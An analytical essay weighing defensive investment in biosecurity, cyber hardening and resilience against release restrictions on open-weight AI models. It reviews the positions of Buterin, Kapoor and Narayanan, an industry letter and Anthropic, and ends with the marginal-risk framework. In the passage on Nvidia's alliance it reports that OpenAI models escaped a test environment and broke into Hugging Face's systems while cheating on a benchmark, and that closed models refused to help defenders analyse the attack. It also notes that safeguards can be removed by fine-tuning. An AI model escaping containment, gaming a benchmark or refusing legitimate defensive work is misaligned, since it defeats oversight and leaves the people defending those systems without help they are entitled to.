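# Defensive investment as an alternative to restricting open-weight AI models

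## Open-weight models, release restrictions and the case for defense instead

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The best of these models can already carry out parts of a cyberattack, and some researchers and officials fear that future ones will help people make biological weapons. One response is to restrict the release of the most capable models. Many opponents of restrictions would instead put money and effort into defenses such as biosecurity, more secure computer systems, and institutions that can keep working after a serious disruption. Some even argue that a well-defended society needs no restrictions at all.

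### What publication changes

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer sets them by training the model, which means running it on a huge number of examples and adjusting the numbers little by little until the outputs improve. The developer of a closed model keeps the files containing the weights private and lets customers send requests through a website or a programming interface, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes the files on the internet. An open-weight developer may still keep its training data and code private, which is why "open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source".

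Once an open-weight model's files are public, nobody can recall them. In a 2024 review, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) pointed out that a download site can delete its copy, but people who already have the files can go on sharing them. Mistral AI released one model, Mixtral 8x7b, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. The developer of a closed model, by contrast, can cut off access to it. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer in the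 world.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with it, because they run it on their own or rented machines. This is a reason for a hospital or a bank to choose open weights, since its confidential data never reaches the developer. It also means that nobody is in a position to notice when a user starts planning an attack.

Third, a model's safeguards can be removed once its weights are released. Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo that by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples they choose. This takes far less skill and computing power than building a model. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, reported about 7,000 models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing weights, that people had deliberately altered to lack safeguards. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit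 CivAI asked one such model, originally Chinese, how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and it answered. This is evidence that the refusals were gone, but not strong evidence of how much the model would help an attacker, since the answer may have been useless. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has noted that safeguards still have some value even if experts can remove them, because they protect against accidents and unsophisticated users.

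People also trick closed models into giving forbidden answers, but the developer of a closed model can detect the misuse, ban the user and repair the safeguard. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* stresses that publishing a model's weights permanently ends all of those options. AISI concludes that releasing a model with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Restricting too little is therefore harder to correct than restricting too much, because a government can relax a rule the next year but cannot get released weights back.

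In late 2026 most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best closed models by months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on a general index of AI capability on December 3. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched the score a closed model had reached about three months earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, released two days before the comparison, was about six months behind. The comparison covers only closed models that the public can use, so open-weight models may be further behind those that laboratories have not released. Many American companies have adopted the Chinese models. In a report published in November, shortly before Ergo's release, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China attributed this to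 cost, ease of customization and near-frontier performance, and found that the United States had no competitive alternative. The Chinese government could itself restrict these models. Xi Jinping has called for both openness and "controllability" in AI, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, judges that the government has not yet decided how to balance them.

### Forms of restriction and forms of defense

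A release restriction is a rule that bans, licenses, delays or limits the publication of model weights. Proposed restrictions vary considerably in severity.

- A ban forbids publication, of open-weight models in general or only of dangerous ones. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, opposes a general ban but would outlaw any model that fails a mandatory safety assessment.
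- A license makes release depend on a government's permission. The June order to Anthropic was a licensing rule, though it concerned access to closed models.
- A delay holds the weights back until some condition is met. Under the scheme in the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, laboratories would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each one only after it had passed an independent risk evaluation. In return they would get protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security.
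- Staged access widens the circle of users step by step. Vetted researchers might receive the weights first, and the public later or never.
- Limits on use leave the weights public but attach terms that forbid certain purposes. NTIA observed that such terms can be hard to enforce.

Mandatory safety testing is a release restriction if models that fail cannot be published. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and in the same statement called for compulsory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

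Some measures that Washington discussed in 2026 would not restrict publication. Lawfare mentions sanctions, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described as "on the table", and liability for companies that host Chinese models. Amodei objects that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. An argument against such a rule may not apply to a rule on publication.

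Defensive investment is spending on measures that reduce the harm an attacker can do, whichever model the attacker uses. Its advocates usually mean spending in three fields: biosecurity, cyber hardening and societal resilience. In biosecurity, a standard example is synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA and RNA to order check the customer's identity and whether the requested sequence belongs to a dangerous organism. Cyber hardening covers work such as finding and patching software flaws before an attacker exploits them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organizations to meet basic security standards and to use AI in their own defense. Societal resilience is the capacity to withstand an attack and recover from it. A hospital can increase its resilience by keeping offline copies of its records and rehearsing working on paper, and the rehearsal helps whether an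 AI-assisted criminal or a burst pipe takes down the network.

### The argument, premise by premise

Put in order, the case for defense instead of restriction looks like this:

1. Restrictions on open-weight models are costly, and they leak.
2. The risk that a released model adds is small, or defenders can meet it.
3. Defense works whichever model the attacker uses.
4. Therefore governments should fund defense and should not restrict release.

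Restrictions burden everyone who relies on open weights for privacy, price or independence from a supplier. A commentary in Just Security, a journal of national security law, argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check their users' identities, which would defeat the purpose of open access and probably stifle American innovation. Another objection, leakage, is that determined people would get the models anyway. A second commentary in Just Security argues that if American developers stopped publishing open models, users around the world would turn to Chinese ones and China's progress would not slow.

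MacCarthy disputes the leakage claim. He argues that attackers need somewhere to download a banned model and somewhere to run it, and that American law can reach both Hugging Face and the big cloud companies. A ban would push dangerous models underground, as bans on other contraband do, and he thinks that would be worthwhile even though some people would still find them. He concedes that facilities outside American jurisdiction are a real gap, and he proposes an agreement with China to address it. Model size matters more than either side tends to acknowledge. NTIA noted that large models are more likely than small ones to depend on commercial data centers, so they are easier to regulate. A model that runs on a laptop is nearly impossible to control once released. The dispute would be settled by evidence of how fast copies spread after a takedown, how much misuse runs on rented servers, and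 whether foreign developers would keep publishing at the same level.

If an equally capable foreign model appears six months after an American one would have, the restriction has given defenders six more months. Whether that was worth the restriction's drawbacks depends on how they used the time.

The premise about added risk contains two claims. The first is that the released model makes little difference, because closed models, search engines and textbooks already offer much the same help. Analysts call this difference marginal risk. Controlled experiments can provide evidence on it by comparing people who attempt a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in, with the model to people who attempt it without the model. The second claim is that the difference may be large but defenders can absorb it. Supporting this claim requires evidence about the defenses themselves, such as how many dangerous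 DNA orders screening catches or how long organizations take to install a patch after its release, which those experiments do not provide. An advocate who first argues that the risk is small and then, when a more capable model arrives, argues that defenders can cope has changed the argument and needs new evidence for it.

The strongest of the premises is that defense works whichever model the attacker uses, at least if "works" means only "helps". Patching a flaw stops criminals from exploiting it whether they use an open-weight model, a closed model they have tricked or stolen, or no AI at all. A release restriction does nothing to stop most of these criminals. But a defense may still fail against an attacker with a more capable model. For example, a screening program that catches a novice's order may miss one that a far more capable model has helped to disguise.

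The two camps disagree about a factual question, whether broad access to a given capability helps attackers or defenders more. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter that Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined, accepts that developers cannot control weights once they are released. It argues that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' to detect and simulate new threats, and that open models spread this ability widely. Amodei thinks it at least as likely that broad access favors the attacker. In biology, he says, a capable enough model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defense takes years even in the best case, as with Operation Warp Speed, the American program that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into production. He presents this as a worry to test before release, and neither he nor the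 letter offers measurements. The relevant evidence is about this offense-defense balance, which could well differ between software and viruses.

Even if all three premises are true, they don't fully support the conclusion. They give ample reason to fund defense, but hardly anyone opposes that. Even the House committees, which are alarmed about Chinese models, recommend stronger defenses. The premises give less reason to avoid restrictions, because a government can do both. An advocate therefore needs to explain why doing one would hinder the other. The industry letter offers the best explanation, arguing that restrictions would take away tools that defenders use. The strength of that argument depends on how many defenders rely on open-weight models for work that they could not do with closed ones.

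### The weak form and the strong form

The argument for defense has a weak form, in which restriction stays in reserve in case models become dangerous enough or defenses fall short, and a strong form, in which defense makes restriction unnecessary at any level of capability. The essay *Responsibility follows control* sides firmly with open weights, but frames the dispute as being about when the risks justify restricting a release, and whether restriction would improve safety or mainly concentrate power in the largest laboratories. The first question assumes that restriction could be justified at some point, which is incompatible with the strong form. The industry letter is harder to place, because its signatories reject prohibition outright but ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", which implies that restrictions might be appropriate later.

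Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* presents one version of the weak form. It argues that open weights are probably unsustainable in the long run, but that restricting them now is not worth the political effort. Governments are bad at preparing for disasters but quick to react to them, so the essay expects the first serious AI-assisted attack to bring restrictions by itself. It also expects that attack to be small, though only probably, because AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective. The essay acknowledges that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack before AI makes a catastrophic one possible.

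The irreversibility of release is a problem for any plan of this kind. A restriction held in reserve can stop only models that haven't been published. If the warning comes from an attack with an open-weight model, that model stays in circulation, along with every other model released by then. The weak form therefore requires a trigger before publication, such as a capability test with a threshold fixed in advance, and an authority ready to act on the result. Without these, the weak form becomes the strong one in practice, because any restriction would come too late.

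The strong form needs much more evidence, because it covers every kind of attack and every level of capability, including levels that no model has reached. Good results in cybersecurity would not establish it, and it would be false if attackers kept a lasting, catastrophic advantage in even one field where restriction could have helped. Proponents can reply that restrictions leak so badly that they would be useless even where defense fails. That may be true, but the argument would also hold in a world with no defenses, so it does not support the claim that defense is enough.

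## What open-weight advocates and defensive accelerationists propose

Hardly anyone who argues for defense explicitly claims that it would be enough at every level of AI capability. Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain and has written at length in favor of defensive technology, would also accept a switch that could turn off most of the world's AI hardware for a year or two. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists who argue against restricting releases, concede that restrictions might help temporarily. The companies behind the July 2026 letter defending open weights did not ask for spending on biosecurity or resilience.

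### Buterin's case for defense

*My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) offered a more cautious optimism than the manifesto in praise of technology and markets that the investor Marc Andreessen had issued a month earlier. Buterin agreed with Andreessen that technology has improved human life enormously and that delaying it by even a decade is very harmful. But he argued that the pursuit of profit will not by itself produce the right technologies, and that AI is dangerous enough to deserve unusual care. He proposed d/acc, or defensive accelerationism, which means speeding up technologies that make defending easier than attacking, preferably ones that people can use without depending on a powerful authority. The "d" also stands for decentralized, democratic and differential. "Differential" refers to an older idea from the effective altruism movement, that society should favor protective technologies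 and discourage dangerous ones.

He divides defense into four kinds:

- Large-scale physical defense means, above all, infrastructure that keeps working in a disaster. Buterin's examples include satellite internet in wartime Ukraine and tools for living without long supply chains, whose collapse would probably cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war.
- Biodefense includes air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, monitoring of sewage for new pathogens, and vaccines that local facilities could make within a month of an outbreak.
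- Cyber defense covers hardened operating systems, secure chips in phones, and cryptographic proofs that let people show, for instance, that they are citizens of a country without revealing who they are.
- Information defense protects people from scams and falsehoods, where they may disagree about who the attacker is. Buterin likes Community Notes, a system on X that attaches a correction to a post when users from across the political spectrum approve of it.

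The essay's political argument, that a world in which defense is easy needs less central power, applies to open-weight models even though they are not its main subject. Switzerland can leave most decisions to its cantons and referendums partly because its mountains make it hard to invade, and Buterin hopes technology can give other societies similar protection. Governments have less reason to violate everyone's privacy in pursuit of hackers if computers are secure, and less reason to go after people who spread disease if vaccines arrive quickly. By the same reasoning, a well-defended society would have less need for an authority that decides who may publish an AI model. Switzerland illustrates this effect but cannot show how large it is, and Buterin concedes that defensive technology does not work in every field.

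In a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Buterin considered a deliberately extreme case, an airborne disease that kills 45% of the people it infects and spreads from each of them to 18 others. He thought air filtering alone might reduce that number to nine or fewer. An epidemic shrinks only when the average patient infects fewer than one other person, so the remaining measures, such as early detection, nasal sprays and fast vaccines, would have to cut transmission by a further factor of nine. Filters already running when an outbreak starts would at least avoid the years of delay that worry Amodei. Buterin guessed that many of the neglected measures would need at most $5 billion of government money.

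He also conceded that the attacker's capability matters. Sewage monitoring tuned to the virus behind COVID-19 could catch a modified version of that virus much more easily than an arbitrary new pathogen. A defense that works against someone who modifies a known virus may therefore fail against someone whose AI model can design a new one.

### Nielsen's objections

The scientist Michael Nielsen responded within days in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023). He admired Buterin's essay but thought it appealed to people's values without explaining how to change the market so that someone would pay for defense. Safety is a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they have paid, so markets supply too little of it. Nielsen argued that the makers of the COVID-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and that the world would be better off in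 the long run if they had earned ten times the profits.

Nielsen also doubted that anyone could sort technologies reliably into offensive and defensive ones. Countries with nuclear weapons have often called them defensive, and most technologies have both uses. This is a particular problem for AI, because a model that finds software flaws may help people exploit them as well as fix them.

A day later he added what he called his one major concern, that there may be "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilization and would be trivially easy to make if anyone knew how. If none exist, Nielsen thinks d/acc is very sensible. If some do, he thinks the only workable protection is not to discover them, and d/acc gives no guidance on how to avoid that. If an open-weight model could work out such a recipe, publishing its weights would make the recipe permanently available to everyone,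 and by assumption no defense would be good enough. Nobody knows whether recipes for ruin exist, but the strong form of the argument for defense holds only if AI never makes one attainable.

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, discussed funding without naming Nielsen. He accepted that projects which avoid central control often have no business model, and proposed new ways to pay for them. In one, which he calls deep funding, jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to a result, and competing AI models extend those judgments to thousands of other projects. He admitted that an earlier method, quadratic funding, tended to become a popularity contest. These methods divide money that somebody has already given, so they answer only part of Nielsen's question. The essay does not discuss recipes for ruin.

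### The restraints Buterin accepts

Buterin wrote that the most compelling criticism of his first essay came from AI safety researchers. They argued that building good defenses might take decades, while very powerful AI might be only a few years away, so society would also have to slow down the dangerous technology. He had already told 80,000 Hours that he gave some weight to timelines of five, 50 and 500 years and wanted work suited to each. In 2025 he described the regulation he would support if the risk were high and time were short.

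Buterin's preferred tool is liability, which makes people pay for the damage they cause. He would put it mainly on users, because they decide what to do with a model, and because pressure on anyone further from the harm might lead to closed models and surveillance of customers. But a user who causes a catastrophe may be anonymous or unable to pay, so he would also accept liability for developers and for companies that offer AI as a service. He suggests extending it to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks on its way to causing a catastrophe. This is his strongest proposal for getting the market to pay for defense, because it would give data centers and biological laboratories a financial reason to improve their security.

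Liability is hard to apply to the developers of open-weight models. Buterin thought this problem was manageable, partly because the most powerful models would probably be closed anyway. As of late 2026, the most powerful models available to the public are closed, but open-weight models are only narrowly behind them.

If liability were not enough, he would build a way to pause AI through its hardware. Industrial AI chips would stop running unless they received signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them unconnected to any military. The signatures would not be tied to particular devices, so the bodies could not exempt one army's machines from a shutdown. The aim would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment, without affecting consumer devices.

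A hardware pause would still work after a model's release, which no release restriction does. Anyone who had downloaded a very large model would still have the files, but most of the machines capable of running it at scale would be off. Defenders would also lose most of their AI. The pause would not affect models small enough to run on a laptop, and Buterin expects there to be more of these, since whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. He therefore calls both liability and the pause stopgaps, meant to allow time for building defenses.

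He is more protective of small models. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he favored an explicit exemption for any model that runs on realistic consumer hardware, because the main advantages of open models, such as privacy and the freedom to modify them, exist only when people can run the models themselves. He also said that SB-1047, a California bill that would have required safety measures for models costing over $100 million to train, was not a threat to open source, because it covered only the most powerful models. He objected instead that the threshold would soon be out of date, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained a leading model for about $6 million.

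None of this is compatible with the strong form. Buterin treats restraint and defense as parts of one plan, in which restraint provides time to build defenses. He does not propose a rule against publishing weights.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan address restrictions on releases more directly in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech law center at Columbia University. They wrote it in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release.

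Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are known for describing AI as a "normal technology" that will change the economy slowly because organizations take a long time to adopt it. They don't apply that argument to misuse, which can come quickly because an attacker has no organization to reform. How much harm misuse does will depend on the offense-defense balance and on how well society has prepared.

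They judge how extraordinary a government measure is by three marks:

- It is precautionary, which means that it restricts people because of harm that someone expects and that has not yet happened.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the developer of a model that a stranger might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

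The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs, especially if something less restrictive would reduce the same risk. This test is sensible, but it separates restriction from defense less clearly than the essay implies. Synthesis screening, which Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, would have the first two marks if a government made it compulsory, because it would burden DNA manufacturers and their honest customers to prevent future attacks. Screening may still be a better policy than restricting open-weight models, since it affects far fewer people.

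Kapoor and Narayanan then compare AI with nuclear weapons. Preventing the spread of those weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It has been possible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no such physical bottleneck for AI, since the basic techniques are public knowledge and a rival state can match the leading models within months. Buterin's pause depends on advanced chips being such a bottleneck. Both views may be partly right. Controlling chips could limit who trains the largest models, but it does little to stop someone from using a model that is already public.

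Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if nonproliferation can delay a dangerous capability by only a few months, governments should spend those months on resilience. A longer delay, they argue, would require restricting open-weight models, then customers' access to closed ones, and perhaps eventually the publication of research. They challenge supporters of restriction to say where the restrictions would end. They expect calls for restriction to return with each new dual-use technology, and point to earlier attempts to control bomb-making instructions and encryption. The first draft of a US bill introduced after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing would have made it a crime to distribute any information about bomb-making online, but the version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped with a crime. This partly undercuts their warning, because legislators did limit the restriction.

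They also argue that restriction is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One breakthrough that made training much cheaper could leave an unprepared society exposed all at once. Resilience spreads protection over many places, so no single failure is decisive. In biology, for instance, an attacker with good instructions must still obtain materials, access equipment and acquire practical skill, and defenders can intervene at each step. But an attacker's task is much harder if they must get past every defense in turn than if they can choose among many targets or suppliers and need only one with poor security.

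Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim that defense is ready. They expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk of cyberattack, and write that restricting access to advanced systems "might be helpful in the short run", though it is not a complete solution while open-weight models are only months behind. They regard chip export controls as a modest intervention. They have few objections to voluntary testing before release, which could give defenders time to prepare. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls such an interval an adaptation buffer. Kapoor and Narayanan predict that governments that neglect resilience will end up taking harsher and less effective measures.

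The essay makes a good case that restriction cannot replace defense, but gives much weaker support for the claim that defense makes restriction unnecessary. Restriction brings only a short delay, but that is as much a reason to use the time well as a reason not to restrict. Kapoor and Narayanan ask their opponents where restriction should stop, but never say what level of danger would justify it.

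### The July 2026 letter and the Open Secure AI Alliance

The dispute became urgent in July 2026 with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that its release prompted the industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The letter came out on July 24 with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the security company CrowdStrike. PPC Land, a marketing news site, counted 77 signatories three days later, and Microsoft reported more than 270 by August 3.

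The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including modified versions that are hard to trace. They respond that closed models are risky too, because they can be breached, can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and create single points of failure when people rely on only a few of them. They also argue that open models let many more people look for vulnerabilities and develop safeguards.

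The letter asks policymakers to provide more computing power for startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods, and avoid premature restrictions on open models. It also asks them not to impose sweeping limits on distillation, the practice of using one model's outputs to train another. It does not request money to secure hospital networks, screen DNA orders or prepare for pandemics, and it does not mention biological weapons. The evaluation methods might improve safety, but the letter lists them as assets for training AI. The signatories largely treat open models themselves as the defense.

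They also want protections to respond to "real and demonstrated harms", and Kapoor and Narayanan are similarly wary of precaution. A company cannot recall open weights, so this approach is less reasonable for them than for products it can recall.

On July 27 Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that develop and share open security tools. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* now lists more than 100 partners. Unlike the letter, the announcement calls for defensive investment. Nvidia wants companies and governments to pay for shared datasets, attack simulators and tools for testing systems by attacking them. Members are contributing some of their own technology, such as Microsoft's system of AI agents that search for exploitable bugs. All of this is for cyber defense. The announcement also urges regulators to treat open models as "defensive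 assets, not liabilities" and warns against blanket restrictions on the most advanced ones.

Nvidia's main evidence is a break-in at Hugging Face that month. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Commercial closed models refused on security grounds to help Hugging Face analyze the attack, so it used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, to examine more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion. The case shows that a closed model's safeguards can hinder defenders during an emergency. Developers could also solve that problem by giving vetted security teams access to closed models that do not refuse such work. A restriction on future, more capable models would still have left GLM 5.2 available to Hugging Face.

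Both sides have money at stake. Axios points out that Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs its chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that only they control. Security companies that signed the letter can build products on open models without paying a frontier laboratory. But a company's business does not always predict its position. Google and OpenAI offer mostly closed models, yet both signed the letter over the first weekend. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI as sharing Anthropic's position. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) says the signings left Anthropic alone in defending a business model on which all three companies depend.

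### Anthropic's position and Masnick's criticism

Dario Amodei published Anthropic's statement on the day the alliance launched. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. He argues that China could train such a model in secret, so publishing weights does not affect this danger. His second concern is misuse for cyber or biological attacks, where he thinks open weights may be riskier than closed models. He calls open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities a public good.

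His remedies follow this ranking. He would counter the first danger by ending sales of advanced chips to China, pursuing smugglers and deterring industrial-scale distillation. For the second, he wants compulsory testing before release, with an exemption for less capable models such as those from startups and universities. Testing would have to be global to be effective, and he thinks China might cooperate because it too has reason to fear AI-assisted biological weapons.

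Amodei does not specify what should happen to a model that fails. Even a test with the same standard for every model could be harder for open models to pass, because the developer of a closed model can add monitoring and safeguards until it passes, while a realistic test of an open-weight model has to assume that users will remove the safeguards. Amodei mentions early research on training methods that might make open weights safer, and he wants to use the tests to determine how large the extra risk is. Like the industry letter, his statement does not propose spending on biosecurity or resilience.

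In the Techdirt article *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, technology policy writer Mike Masnick (2026) accuses Amodei of opposing a ban while attacking the conditions that make good open-weight models possible. He concentrates on distillation, arguing that if compulsory tests catch dangerous capabilities regardless of how a model acquired them, a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only protects American companies from cheaper rivals.

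This is largely right about misuse. But Amodei proposed the crackdown mainly because of the danger from authoritarian states, and a test before release would not catch a model that a government secretly trained for its army. A crackdown might also lengthen the capability lag, giving defenders more time, if distillation accounts for much of China's progress. Masnick doubts the more dramatic claims about distillation, noting that Anthropic's Fable 5 had been available too briefly for Kimi K3 to have copied it.

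Masnick accepts that safety testing is important but fears that a legal requirement would become expensive paperwork that only the largest companies could manage. Amodei's exemption would protect many small developers, but not a company that builds a highly capable model without a big laboratory's budget, which is the kind of competitor that matters most to Masnick.

He also compares open weights to open-source software, where public code has historically helped people fix flaws faster. The comparison applies to defects that a model's users want to repair, but not to misuse, since an attacker has no reason to install a safer version and no one else can patch the copy on the attacker's machine.

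Anthropic has itself objected to a restriction, calling the Commerce Department's June order disproportionate. According to The Next Web, the company argued that the capability in question was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Advocates of open weights make the same argument about marginal risk. Anthropic can consistently object to one abrupt order while supporting general testing, but if availability elsewhere counts against restricting a closed model, it should also count against restricting an open one.

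### The fear of concentrated power

Much of the opposition to restrictions comes less from confidence in defense than from fear of whoever would impose them. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that a worldwide pause on AI would need something close to global government, and that people would then try to take it over for other purposes, such as banning genetic enhancement. Kapoor and Narayanan worry about a permanent expansion of the state's control over what people build and publish. The letter's signatories and Masnick worry more about dependence on a handful of companies. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, makes the related charge that large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors, a form of regulatory capture.

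Amodei shares some of this concern. He told Fortune (2026) that AI tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models take so much computing to train and run, and that open models only partly solve this because they need that computing too. Nielsen made a similar point about open-source software in 2023, saying that very few people have the skill and resources to modify it. Amodei said he favored rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their particular risks.

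Someone who fears concentrated power enough might reasonably reject restrictions and accept a higher risk of attack to avoid it. But deciding that the risk is worth bearing is not evidence that defenses will remove it.

People who fear concentrated power do not always oppose restrictions on AI. In 2023 Buterin ran nine small online polls asking whether people would rather see a single group monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year head start or everyone wait ten years. In all nine, a majority chose to wait. Nielsen objected that Buterin's followers are unusually hostile to central authority, so the polls can't show what the public wants. They do suggest that some people who distrust authority dislike unequal restrictions more than strict ones. Buterin wondered whether a ban on extremely advanced AI research might be more popular than licensing if governments also required developers to open-source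 whatever remained legal.

### Who holds which form

Buterin holds the weak form. Kapoor and Narayanan do too, though they want far stronger justification before restricting anything. The letter's position is unclear, and so is the alliance's, because opposing "blanket" restrictions leaves room for narrower ones, which its members never describe. Masnick comes closest to the strong form. He would let the technology proceed and deal with dangers along the way, but he bases this on the history of technology and the value of competition, and doesn't argue that defenses would suffice. Amodei holds neither form, since he wants compulsory testing now.

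| Source | Form | Restrictions accepted | Defense proposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buterin | Weak | Liability; a hardware pause of one or two years; possibly a ban on the most advanced research | Physical, biological, cyber and information defense |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Weak, with a high bar | Voluntary testing before release; chip export controls; perhaps short-term limits on access | Cyber hardening, synthesis screening, tracking of dangerous materials |
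| Microsoft and the letter's other signatories | Unclear | None named; they oppose "premature" restrictions | Access to capable open models for defenders |
| Nvidia, for the alliance | Unclear | Rules against malicious misuse; opposes "blanket" restrictions | Shared open tools for cyber defense |
| Masnick | Closest to strong | None named; wary of compulsory testing | No specific program |
| Anthropic | Neither | Compulsory testing of highly capable models; chip controls; action against distillation | None in the July statement |

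## Marginal risk and what a released model adds to existing danger

Opponents of restrictions often argue that a released model adds little to existing danger. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., February 2024) proposed a method for checking such claims, and later work usually starts from it. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) was then preparing a report for the president on open-weight models, and NTIA also used the concept of marginal risk in that report.

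The idea of marginal risk has been applied to deliberate misuse. An open-weight model can give accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic, but the internet can too. Someone who tests only the model will therefore overestimate how much risk it adds.

### The five properties and the six steps

The method starts from five properties that distinguish open-weight models from closed ones: broader access, greater customizability, local use, no way to withdraw access, and no way to monitor or moderate use. Access can spread further than a license allows, as it did in March 2023, when Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who accepted a non-commercial license and the weights quickly leaked. Some monitoring is still possible when companies host open-weight models for paying customers, because those companies know which models their customers are running and could cooperate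 with the developer.

The same properties account for the benefits of open weights. Some of the differences between open and closed models are smaller than they look, because OpenAI already let customers fine-tune one of its closed models, and researchers had found that this could weaken its safeguards too.

For each kind of misuse, an analyst then works through six steps, which the authors adapted from computer security:

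1. **Threat identification.** Name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, who that would be and what resources they have.
2. **Existing risk.** Establish how much of this harm happens without open-weight models.
3. **Existing defenses.** Describe what already protects people, such as spam filters or criminal law, and how well it works.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Work out what open-weight models add, given the existing risk and defenses.
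5. **Ease of defending against new risks.** Estimate how far new or improved defenses could reduce that addition.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what the analysis takes for granted, such as how quickly models will improve.

A model's marginal risk depends not only on the model but also on existing defenses and how easily society can defend against new risks. A model that helps people order dangerous DNA, for example, adds less risk where manufacturers screen their orders well. A government could therefore lower that model's marginal risk by investing in better screening, without changing the model or restricting its release.

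However, analysts can judge an existing defense by its track record, but they can only forecast a possible one. Kapoor and colleagues reasonably ask analysts to anticipate how defenses will change in response to a threat, but this allows an analyst to count a defense that nobody has paid for. Nielsen's point that markets supply too little safety is a reason to discount such forecasts. Even if the defense is eventually built, people are exposed from the model's release until the defense is ready.

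The paper's policy advice also leans toward defense. It recommends that governments fund independent research on marginal risk and, if the risk proves significant, consider further intervention, such as hardening whatever attackers would target. It opposes rules that heavily burden open-weight developers without sufficient justification.

### A worked case: finding software flaws

The paper applies all six steps to automated vulnerability detection, which means using software to search other software for security flaws. The possible attackers range from lone hackers to governments.

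Cyberattacks were already a substantial risk before open-weight models. Attackers had long used fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until something breaks, and free toolkits such as Metasploit. They also had an advantage because they needed to find only one usable flaw, while defenders had to worry about all of them. Organizations could already defend themselves by running the same tools first and fixing what they found, layering their protections so that one flaw did not expose everything, and paying outsiders to report bugs.

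Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for software flaws with open-weight models. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools that supposedly did this, but it was unclear whether the tools used open-weight models. Keeping a model closed would not necessarily have helped either. Its developer can watch for misuse, but a request to find flaws in code looks much the same whether it comes from a criminal or from the programmer. Kapoor and colleagues gave ChatGPT and Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, code containing a recently reported flaw, and both found it.

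Defending against the new risk looked fairly easy. Language models had already helped a popular fuzzer test more code, and Google was using them to explain what malicious files do. The authors also thought analysis at machine speed would favor defenders, who have better access to their own systems. They concluded that the marginal risk was low.

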